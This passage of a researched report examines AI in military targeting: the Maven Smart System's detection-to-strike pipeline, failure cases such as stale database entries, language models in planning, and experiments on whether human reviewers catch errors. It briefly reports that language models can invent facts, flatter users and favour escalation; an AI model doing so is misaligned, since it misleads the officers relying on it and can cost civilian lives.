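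The same data can mislead an investigator or a promotion board. Suppose a patrol leader reports that she searched a house, but her recorded track stops 40 metres short of it. She may have lied, or a steep valley may have made the satellite fix inaccurate. The record could also clear her of a false accusation, if the investigator understands its margin of error. Health data is even easier to misread. A poor sleep score may reflect night duty or a new baby, and a fast pulse may come from illness, fear or climbing a hill. If soldiers think a bad score could keep them from being promoted, some will leave their watches in their lockers, and medics will lose the data too.

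American rules only partly limit these uses. The main health-privacy law, HIPAA, lets doctors give commanders the medical information they need for a mission. Pentagon rules restrict this for mental health care so that soldiers aren't afraid to seek help. HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers and insurers, so it may not cover heart rates that a unit collects directly from watches. The Privacy Act restricts the release of government records about named people, but officials in the same department may see a record if they need it for their work. Neither law gives soldiers a general right to refuse tracking on operations.

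Consent also means less in an army than elsewhere. When American soldiers log in to a military computer, a notice says that using it means consenting to monitoring. A soldier who needs the computer to do her job can hardly decline. The Pentagon is more careful about consent in medical and scientific research, where it forbids superiors to influence whether their subordinates take part and keeps them out of recruitment sessions. For operational tracking, the army can order a soldier to wear the device. It would be more honest to call this an order and to set limits on who may see the data, for what purpose and for how long. Consent to wear a voluntary health watch means something only if she can refuse without her commander finding out.

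There seems to be little public research on what soldiers think of wearables that report to their superiors. Strava's popularity is poor evidence that soldiers would accept these devices, because Strava users choose what to post and who sees it. A soldier may be happy to show friends a run that she wouldn't want a promotion board to see. A good survey would ask separately about sharing data with medics, squad leaders and promotion boards, and would keep the answers from the soldiers' superiors.

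### Ways to show less

Armies can reduce what a tracking system reveals, but a measure that hides a soldier from the enemy may not protect her privacy. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Effect on radio detection | Effect on stored data | Cost in a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device reports for the whole squad | Fewer transmitters to detect | No separate record for each soldier | A soldier who is separated from the squad has no symbol |
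| Every device reports, but the map shows one symbol per squad | None | None, unless the server also deletes individual reports | Small, if rescuers can open the individual positions |
| Less frequent reports | Fewer chances to detect each device | A coarser record | A larger area to search |
| Radio silence | No signal to detect while it lasts | No new reports reach headquarters; old ones remain | Headquarters may not know that anyone needs help |
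| Access by role | None | Fewer people can open the records | Delay, if the rescue team lacks permission |

A device that reports its position every ten minutes transmits 144 times a day, compared with 1,440 times for one that reports every minute. But if a walking soldier's device breaks just before its next report, with the longer interval she may be ten times as far from her last known position, and rescuers would have to search an area 100 times as large. An emergency button that sends a report at once helps if she is conscious and the device still works.

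A soldier under radio silence can still find her own position, because a satellite-navigation receiver can work without transmitting, but she disappears from the map used to keep friendly artillery away from her. Her headquarters therefore needs to mark the area where her unit is operating and forbid fire into it until the silence ends.

Limiting access by role can preserve more of the benefits. A squad leader could see each of her soldiers while the division saw only company symbols, and an evacuation crew could see a soldier's position only after someone reported that soldier wounded. The 10th Mountain Division's network already limited access by rank in 2013, though not for security or privacy.

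Rules limiting private devices also need to be clear. UNIAN reported that soldiers were still posting workouts months after Central Command restricted the disclosure of locations. The command would not say whether the restrictions covered the fitness app Strava or whether it had disciplined anyone for breaking them.

An army can also delete old position records. After a week, most are of little use to rescuers, but a thief or a promotion board could still want them. Deleting all of them would also destroy evidence of where troops were, which investigators might need to explain a mistaken strike. One compromise is to move older records out of the command system, let only investigators open them, and delete them on a fixed date unless a case is still open.

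## How does AI turn sensor data into proposed targets?

Each enemy symbol on a commander's map starts as a sensor reading, and software now does much of the interpretation. It finds shapes in images, identifies them, links them to other reports and proposes some of them as possible targets. With each step, the list of candidates gets shorter and less of the evidence behind it remains visible. The best-documented example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, although most public knowledge of it comes from the Pentagon, the system's maker and interviews by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

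### How Maven grew from a video project into a targeting system

Maven started because drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, approved the project to search the video with AI, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it until late 2021. In the demonstration that impressed Work, a model that had cost $120,000 to train put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

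The first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that it examined video one still at a time, so a label could appear in one frame and vanish in the next. The Maven team sent a specialist to help. Users had to decide such things as whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

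Google, an early contractor, pulled out after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, then built the map display that became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in a day. The Americans called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting Russia. By March 2026 all US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run American operations, were using the system, according to Manson (2026), in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*.

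The name Maven covers more than one product. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the Maven programme, which also produces image-recognition software, from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the results alongside other data. People often confuse the two when they quote figures. In May 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, counted 20,000 active users of his agency's Maven tool, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS gives the same number for the Maven Smart System and extrapolates to about 80,000 users now, based on Palantir's claim that its users double every six months. That estimate may start from another product's user count.

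The system's map shows friendly forces as well as targets, and users can switch each kind of data on or off. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the system still mainly provides an intelligence picture, because it doesn't plan missions or keep thousands of drones out of each other's way.

### From a picture to an approved strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck parked beside a warehouse. Public descriptions suggest the truck would go through roughly seven steps before becoming a target, though units can combine or reorder them.

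**Detection.** Developers train a detector on many images in which people have marked the objects of interest. The detector scans the new photograph and draws a box around anything similar enough to those objects, and Maven displays the boxes in yellow. If the developers trained the detector to find trucks and launchers but not playgrounds, a playground behind the warehouse gets no box, and an officer who looks only at the map won't know it is there.

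The software classifies each object it detects by giving it a label and a confidence score, such as "missile launcher, 0.82". It may also have scored the same vehicle 0.11 as a fuel tanker and 0.07 as a crane, but a map symbol usually has room for only one label. Software can also classify radio signals by comparing their frequency and timing with a library of known transmitters. Some systems, such as Israel's Lavender, score people instead of objects.

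A score of 0.82 means an 82 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher only if the developers have calibrated the scores well, so that about 82 of every 100 objects with that score are launchers. Even then, this holds only for images like the ones they tested. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. They could do this because they knew what they were looking at and had engineers beside them.

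Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score below which a detection doesn't appear on the screen. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are launchers. At a low threshold, the detector finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 198 other vehicles, or 2 per cent of them. Only 31 per cent of the flags are then correct, because ordinary vehicles are far more common. At a higher threshold, it might find 70 launchers and wrongly flag only 30 other vehicles, so 70 per cent of the flags are correct but 30 launchers are missed. The commander sees only the flagged vehicles and may not see the threshold.

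Accounts of early Maven's accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both can be true if the first figure measures how often the software named real objects correctly and the second measures how many of its detections were right.

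Software next looks for other reports about the same place, such as an intercepted radio call or an informant's tip, and merges them into one track. The track may show two positions 60 metres apart as a single point, and it may keep a label without recording that an analyst disputed it.

Merging can also count the same evidence twice. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that the warehouse holds missiles, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is nine times as likely if the missiles are there as if they aren't. The odds become even, or 50 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength gives:

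odds = 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9 to 1, or 90 per cent

If the second report only repeats the first, the chance is still 50 per cent. The officer sees two reports that agree on the screen, and can't tell whether they are independent without tracing both to their origin.

**Ranking.** The software then sorts the tracks, usually by priorities the commander has set. A high rank means the target would be valuable if its label is right, but it doesn't make the label more likely to be right, so a possible launcher can rank above a clearly identified supply truck. Tracks far down the list remain in the system, but a busy staff may never reach them.

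**Nomination.** In a public demonstration in March 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, turned a detection into a proposed target with "left click, right click, left click", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The proposal then moves through a workflow. Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) describes a board like those offices use to manage projects. Each target is a card that staff move between columns such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". Users can attach photographs and documents to a card, and a log lists every change.

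The officer now reads a card about a missile launcher instead of examining a blurred shape in a photograph. The photograph may be one click away, but the officer can read the whole card without opening it. The workbench also shows users only the columns their role allows. This protects secrets, but it may prevent the analyst who doubted the picture from seeing how far the target has progressed.

People check the software's output. Lyddane (2024), in *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence*, describes a five-person team in Qatar that used Maven for strikes in the Middle East. An intelligence analyst received the filtered data, and operations staff validated it against the commander's objective before passing it to the Army's artillery system. This validation mainly tests whether a target is worth hitting, so someone still has to check whether the target is labeled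 correctly.

The software proposes aircraft or artillery that could attack the truck and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A ranked list of weapons makes it easy to overlook the option of watching the truck for another hour.

An officer then approves or rejects the strike and can watch the result in the same system. Approval can trigger further automatic steps. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports an example from a company representative in which the software sends the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Two people have then agreed to the strike, but the pilot may know less about the target than the officer did.

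### How an old database entry gets through

Now suppose the warehouse really did hold missiles eight years ago. A furniture company has since moved in, but nobody has updated the military database.

The detector correctly finds a building at the recorded coordinates, and the classifier correctly labels the vehicle outside as a cargo truck. The merging software matches the new photograph to the old record by location, so the track now has the label "missile store" and an image taken this morning. The image confirms only that the building exists, but it makes the whole record look current. The ranking software puts the building near the top because missile stores are a priority. A check against the no-strike list finds nothing because nobody has added the furniture company to it. The software then selects a bomb suited to the building, and the officer receives accurate coordinates, a sharp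 photograph and a row of completed checks.

All the software in this example worked as its developers intended, so a better image classifier would not have helped. The process lacked a check that someone had recently confirmed what people use the building for. Palantir says that its workbench can warn users about the age of intelligence. This would help if the workbench measures age from the last time someone confirmed the building's use, but the warning would not appear if it measures age from the latest photograph. The brochure doesn't specify which date the workbench uses.

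Staff working from paper files could make the same mistake. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI and humans alike are only as good as the data they can draw on. (At that time the Pentagon was still investigating the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and it was unclear whether AI had played any part.) But a clerk who spends an hour collecting files on one warehouse may notice that the newest page about its use is eight years old, and staff lose that chance to notice when software collects the files in a second.

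### Image classifiers and language models

Since 2024 the Pentagon has also been adding large language models, which generate text and can answer questions about documents. These models do different jobs from the image detectors described so far, and they fail in different ways. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks.

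| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Photographs, video frames, radar images | Reports, questions, lists of earlier detections |
| Produces | A box, a label and a score | A summary, an answer or a suggested plan |
| Typical error | Misses a launcher, or labels a crane as one | Leaves out a report, or presents a guess as a fact |
| How to test it | Compare its labels with images whose content is known | Harder, because a summary can be wrong in many ways and several plans may be acceptable |

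Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time, according to CSIS. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. But if a classifier often mistakes lorries for launchers, a language model summarising its output may describe launchers gathering in a certain square every Tuesday, when the vehicles are lorries arriving for a weekly market. The summary would read well but have no confidence score. Users could ask the model for one, but they couldn't rely on it unless someone had checked such scores against the facts.

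According to GZERO Media (2026), the US military knows that language models can invent facts, flatter their users and favour escalation, but doesn't yet have sufficient fixes.

Colonel Ryan Bell, a brigade commander in the 101st Airborne Division, gave AI systems Army doctrine and about 25,000 reports from drone sensors during an exercise, as Siegel reported for a defence news site. He found them helpful for analysing the mission and said that language models sped up the writing of orders. But he said they were "not good for developing courses of action", which he left to experienced staff. Palantir advertised that use of AI in a 2023 demonstration of planned features, in which an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield and received proposed courses of action. Bell, unlike Palantir, had no product to sell, but he was describing one exercise, and the systems may have improved since.

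The choice of language model is also unsettled. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but it was unclear which Maven would use. A different model may summarise the same reports differently, so testing Claude would reveal little about its replacement.

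### The demand for speed and volume

According to Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026), Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, a senior officer in the Army's multidomain command in Europe, said in February 2026 that a war there might require the Army to process "upwards of 1,500 targets a day", which he called "beyond the human scope". This is a planning estimate, but it is well above the rates reported for the American campaign in Iran. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or 500 a day, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

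These figures count strikes, whereas other published figures use broader measures. Probasco describes an Army goal of making 1,000 good decisions an hour, but this includes decisions to dismiss a target. An army could therefore meet the goal in an hour by correctly rejecting 990 false alarms and striking no more than 10 targets.

Bell described a system called Strike-AI, designed to cut the time from detection to strike to under a minute. It helps recognise a target and automatically sends a request to artillery or to a drone that explodes on impact. An army may have only a minute to hit a rocket launcher that will drive away after firing, but it could use a slower process for fixed targets such as warehouses. Siegel's article doesn't report how fast Strike-AI was in practice or how often it was right.

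Pickler puts more weight on linking facts across thousands of reports than on saving seconds. He said this was the main benefit of the AI system his soldiers tested, which was still in development, and that it could take "minutes instead of months", according to Dagens. For example, the system might connect ship movements, power cuts and supply deliveries that no single analyst would have remembered together.

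The Army wants this system to agree with human analysts up to 90 or 95 per cent of the time. At 1,500 targets a day, that would leave 75 to 150 disagreements for someone to resolve. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the analyst and the software may both have relied on the eight-year-old entry about the warehouse.

Pickler treats the number of targets as set by the enemy. That would probably be largely true if Russia attacked a NATO country. When the United States starts a bombing campaign, its leaders have more choice about how much to hit and how quickly, and a tool that makes targets easier to find may tempt them to strike more.

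### The military's case for these tools

The best argument for AI in targeting is that people were already missing information. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. An image that nobody reviews can show a launcher about to fire or a family in a courtyard. Stanley added that people who stare at screens for 16 hours get tired and distracted, and a classifier at least does not.

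Better records are another benefit. In Afghanistan in 2011, an earlier Palantir system combined scattered reports and showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Cukor had struggled with poor records in that war, which was part of why he wanted Maven. A system that logs each change to a target could also help investigators after a mistaken strike, if the log shows what evidence people opened as well as which buttons they pressed.

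Supporters also say that AI gives commanders more time for judgement. Cukor recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, which is 18 minutes of analysis in a ten-hour shift. If software halved the time spent collecting data, an analyst would gain almost five hours. But she would have to collect data for any extra cases too, so if headquarters gave her nearly twice as many, she would have no more time to analyse each one than before.

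Bell said his brigade used the time it saved to issue orders about 72 hours before the defence began, instead of at the last minute, so the battalions could rehearse and fix problems. The published results from the Iran campaign are mostly counts of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", according to DefenseScoop, but that speed doesn't show whether his staff spent the saved time checking targets or carrying out more strikes. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify targets was quietly eroding.

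### What independent tests show

The most famous claim about Maven comes from Probasco's 2024 study, which reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. To explain how the Army built the system, Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise. The study does not define "performance" or give error rates for either cell.

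The corps achieved this in exercises, where nobody lives near the targets. The 20 people also had help from company engineers who worked alongside the soldiers, and at least 21 companies contributed software. Some of the work had therefore moved out of the cell to people who weren't included in the 20. The productivity gain was probably still large, but it doesn't mean that 20 people could make the same decisions equally well in a real war.

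Two later accounts made the claim stronger without adding a new test. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the corps had matched or even exceeded the old cell, and CSIS later quoted Probasco's passage as a striking measure of productivity.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Published independent test? |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco's research on exercises | No |
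| Targeting time falls from hours to minutes | The agency's director, about one unit in one exercise | No |
| Language models raise processing from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day | Manson, in GZERO Media; CSIS cites an unnamed official for a fivefold gain | No |
| AI helped hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stanley's sworn declaration | No; it also doesn't isolate AI's contribution |
| Under a minute from detection to strike | Bell, describing a design aim | No |

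These claims are mostly about speed, but at least one test has compared the software's accuracy with people's. Human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time. Maven did worse outside deserts, which featured in much of its training data. Newer versions may well have closed the gap.

The Maven programme hired a company to test its algorithms continuously, and in 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general praised the team's contract management. But good contract management doesn't show how often the software mistakes a crane for a launcher. To measure that, testers could give staff the same cases with and without Maven, include some outdated records and civilian buildings, and count the wrongly nominated targets as well as the minutes saved.

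On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. In his memo he promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear responsibility for performance, according to DefenseScoop. By then the system was already helping to select targets in Iran. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had succeeded because it had "very little structure", and worried that becoming a program of record might stifle it. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official wondered whether the military would start "doing targeting off of it, rather than just coming up with targets" for humans to review.

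The Army is preparing to train many more people on Maven. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the U.S. Army reports that its instructors are writing a standard eight-hour course for operators. A soldier can probably learn to use a map and a target board in that time. Learning to recognise a bad detection takes practice on cases where the software is wrong, and the instructors will have to decide how much of the course to spend on them.

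## Can a human supervisor catch the system's mistakes?

A human supervisor can catch some of the system's mistakes, provided they have a way to find out that the screen is wrong. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, wrote in a March 2026 post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). That promise does not guarantee that the person deciding can tell a bad target from a good one.

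A military database might still list a warehouse as a missile store years after a furniture company moved in. To catch the error, the officer reviewing the target has to notice that something may be wrong, even though the entry looks complete. He then needs information from outside the database, such as recent drone footage of customers loading sofas, and enough time to get it. He must also be free to reject the target because of a doubt, without having to prove that the building is harmless. If any of these is missing, the others achieve little, since an officer with time but no second source, for example, can only reread the old entry.

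Experiments have mostly tested the noticing. They usually hand people the information they need, and no colonel is waiting for the answer.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar watching by having volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. An officer reviewing target nominations has a similar job if nearly all of them are sound.

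An automated aid adds new ways for its user to make mistakes. In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (ignoring it when it would help). Researchers now usually call these automation bias and algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin explain in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as the officer would if he approved the strike on the furniture warehouse. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the aid gave no alert. The officer might overlook a playground next to a real missile store because the software never drew a box around it.

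Linda Skitka and colleagues produced both errors in a simulated cockpit in 1999. Students without an aid caught 97 per cent of the events they had to watch for. Students with a usually reliable aid caught only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to announce them. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations about two thirds of the time, even though their other instruments showed that the aid was wrong.

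In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied this research to urgent military decisions. She warned that once a computer offers a solution, people tend not to look for information that contradicts it, and that time pressure makes this worse.

More reliable software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a reason to worry that the reviewer will miss mistakes, but not necessarily to prefer worse software, as the arithmetic below shows.

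### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds per picture and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

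People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to defer to it. Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent for those at the top. The rate was three or four percentage points higher in harder rounds.

Switching isn't always a mistake, however. The average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and so had little reason to trust a first answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to software than of who defers wrongly. The software also helped some respondents correct themselves. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background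 increased.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They analysed the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

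The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. Military training may explain the remaining gap, but the researchers did not test that, and the civilians had answered three years before the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that ignoring good advice is the more common failure. The 45 per cent figure looks too high. They say it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but they count 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number expected if they included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). If they did include every such round, they counted cadets who agreed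 with the AI's correct answer from the start as rejecting its advice, because those cadets didn't switch.

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers told them that the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Giving more weight to a well-tested aid is sensible if the description of the testing is right. But an officer who hears that his software has passed extensive tests may trust it too much in a snowy town if most of those tests took place in a desert.

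Respondents in this experiment could make only errors of commission, so it offers no evidence of how often a cadet would miss something because the AI didn't flag it.

### Soldiers who distrusted the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the most direct challenge so far to a common assumption among lawyers and ethicists who write about AI targeting, that officers will approve whatever the machine proposes. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence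 officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

His result concerns participants' willingness to approve a strike, not their ability to spot a wrong one. A soldier could approve fewer of the software's targets and still approve the furniture warehouse. The gap between software and human sources also disappeared when participants received more detailed information. More detail helps if it lets them check the target, but details from the same outdated database only make the mistake more convincing.

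A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching. He contrasted their caution with reports that Israeli operators had approved some of Lavender's targets in as little as 20 seconds.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had officer cadets watch video clips through a simulated gunsight and decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had a correct AI label, some an incorrect one and some none. The first round had 54 participants and clear video, and the second had 27 different participants and darker, blurred video.

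The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. Cadets made the correct decision 77.6 per cent of the time with clear video and 69.4 per cent with blurred video. Most of their mistakes came in clips where the person might be holding an oddly shaped camera. In the clear round, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a man in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32 per cent when he carried the camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions, so the cadets seem to have ignored help on the clips they found hardest. They were usually confident even when they were wrong.

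The samples were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Still, the Australian Army Research Centre reasonably concludes from the project's simulations that researchers shouldn't assume people give an aid's output any weight.

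These results fit a pattern outside the military. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job.

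Soldiers who take their work seriously may therefore be less gullible than critics fear, at least at first. But the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither could test how an officer behaves after seeing the same software be right for six months. The artillery targeter also started out sceptical of Maven, but later clicked "accept, accept, accept" on its suggestions.

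### How many approved targets would be right?

A reviewer can reject most of the software's mistakes and still approve more wrong targets than right ones, because lawful targets are rare among everything the sensors detect.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of the 10,000 objects in an area are lawful targets. The software flags 90 per cent of the targets and 5 per cent of the other objects, which gives 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flags are correct.

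A reviewer then keeps 95 per cent of the true flags and rejects 80 per cent of the false ones:

true flags approved = 90 × 0.95 = 85.5

false flags approved = 495 × 0.20 = 99

share right = 85.5 / (85.5 + 99) ≈ 46 per cent

The review has tripled the share of targets that are correct, but more than half of the approved ones are still wrong. If haste cuts the reviewer's rejection rate to 50 per cent, he approves 247.5 false flags and the correct share of approved targets falls to 26 per cent. The table shows two other cases.

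| Case | True flags approved | False flags approved | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One careful reviewer | 85.5 | 99 | 46% |
| One hasty reviewer | 85.5 | 247.5 | 26% |
| Two careful reviewers who judge independently and must both approve | 81.2 | 19.8 | 80% |
| Software that flags only 0.1% of ordinary objects, with one hasty reviewer | 85.5 | 5 | 95% |

A single reviewer would have to reject about 98 of every 100 false flags for 90 per cent of approved targets to be right. A second reviewer helps a lot, but only if the two make different mistakes. If both read the same outdated entry, the second will probably approve what the first approved, and the share of approved targets that are right may stay near 46 per cent.

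Better software may well make the reviewer lazier, as the finding about highly accurate aids suggests, but in the last row he approves 5 false flags instead of 99 because there are so few to catch. Even if he approved everything, the total would be about 10. Improving the software therefore prevents more wrong approvals than keeping the reviewer alert, as long as its error rate in the field is that low. If the rate rises because the weather changes or the enemy starts using decoys, a reviewer who has stopped looking is the least likely to notice.

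None of these reviews recovers the ten lawful targets that the software missed.

### How long does a reviewer have?

The US Army plans for up to 1,500 targets a day in a war in Europe. If each target is one nomination, a single reviewer working around the clock would have 58 seconds per nomination. Ten reviewers on duty at once would each have 9.6 minutes per nomination. A 20-person cell like the one in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises could keep ten reviewers on duty in twelve-hour shifts, but only if its members did nothing else.

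The number of reviewers needed on duty is easy to work out:

reviewers = nominations per day × minutes per check / 1,440

Spending half an hour on each nomination would require about 31 people on duty at any moment, or 94 across three eight-hour shifts. A large army could find that many, but it would also have to plan for busy periods, since nominations don't arrive evenly. If half of the day's total came in four hours, ten reviewers would have just over three minutes for each.

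An officer can open a photograph and read its date in 58 seconds, and can search another database and perhaps telephone someone in 9.6 minutes. Neither is enough time to see who goes in and out of a building, which may take a drone several hours. Assigning more reviewers does not provide more drones for this, so a headquarters can have plenty of people checking targets and still lack the information that would expose a mistake.

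Reviewers could spend more time on doubtful nominations than on routine ones. If ten of them gave 1,350 routine nominations half a minute each, they would have about 90 minutes for each of the other 150. This works well when doubtful nominations are easy to recognize. But the furniture warehouse would get only half a minute, because its sharp photograph and complete record would make it look routine.

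Time pressure also makes it harder for a reviewer to reject a target. Approving one takes a single click, while rejecting it may mean writing an explanation as the queue grows. Experiments rarely include this pressure. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers, rather than the operator's bias, are to blame for the resulting errors. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had been trained to trust its system in roughly this way.

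### What Congress heard in September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan commission of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none from the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software. They mostly presented arguments rather than new measurements, but several of their points directly concern what a supervisor can do.

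Oliverio quoted Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said a faster kill chain makes it hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

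Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that the debate pays too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He asked instead whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular place and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Statistical software can give very different answers after a small change in its inputs, so knowing its past mistakes may not help a supervisor recognise new ones.

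Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. This matters for supervisors as well as for Congress, because a reviewer who never learns which of his approved targets were wrong can't improve. After a year, he may mistake the lack of complaints for a good record. Feldstein also defended some uses of AI, such as verifying intelligence and detecting changes in images. Software that detected a new shop sign and parked cars outside the warehouse might have given the officer reason to doubt.

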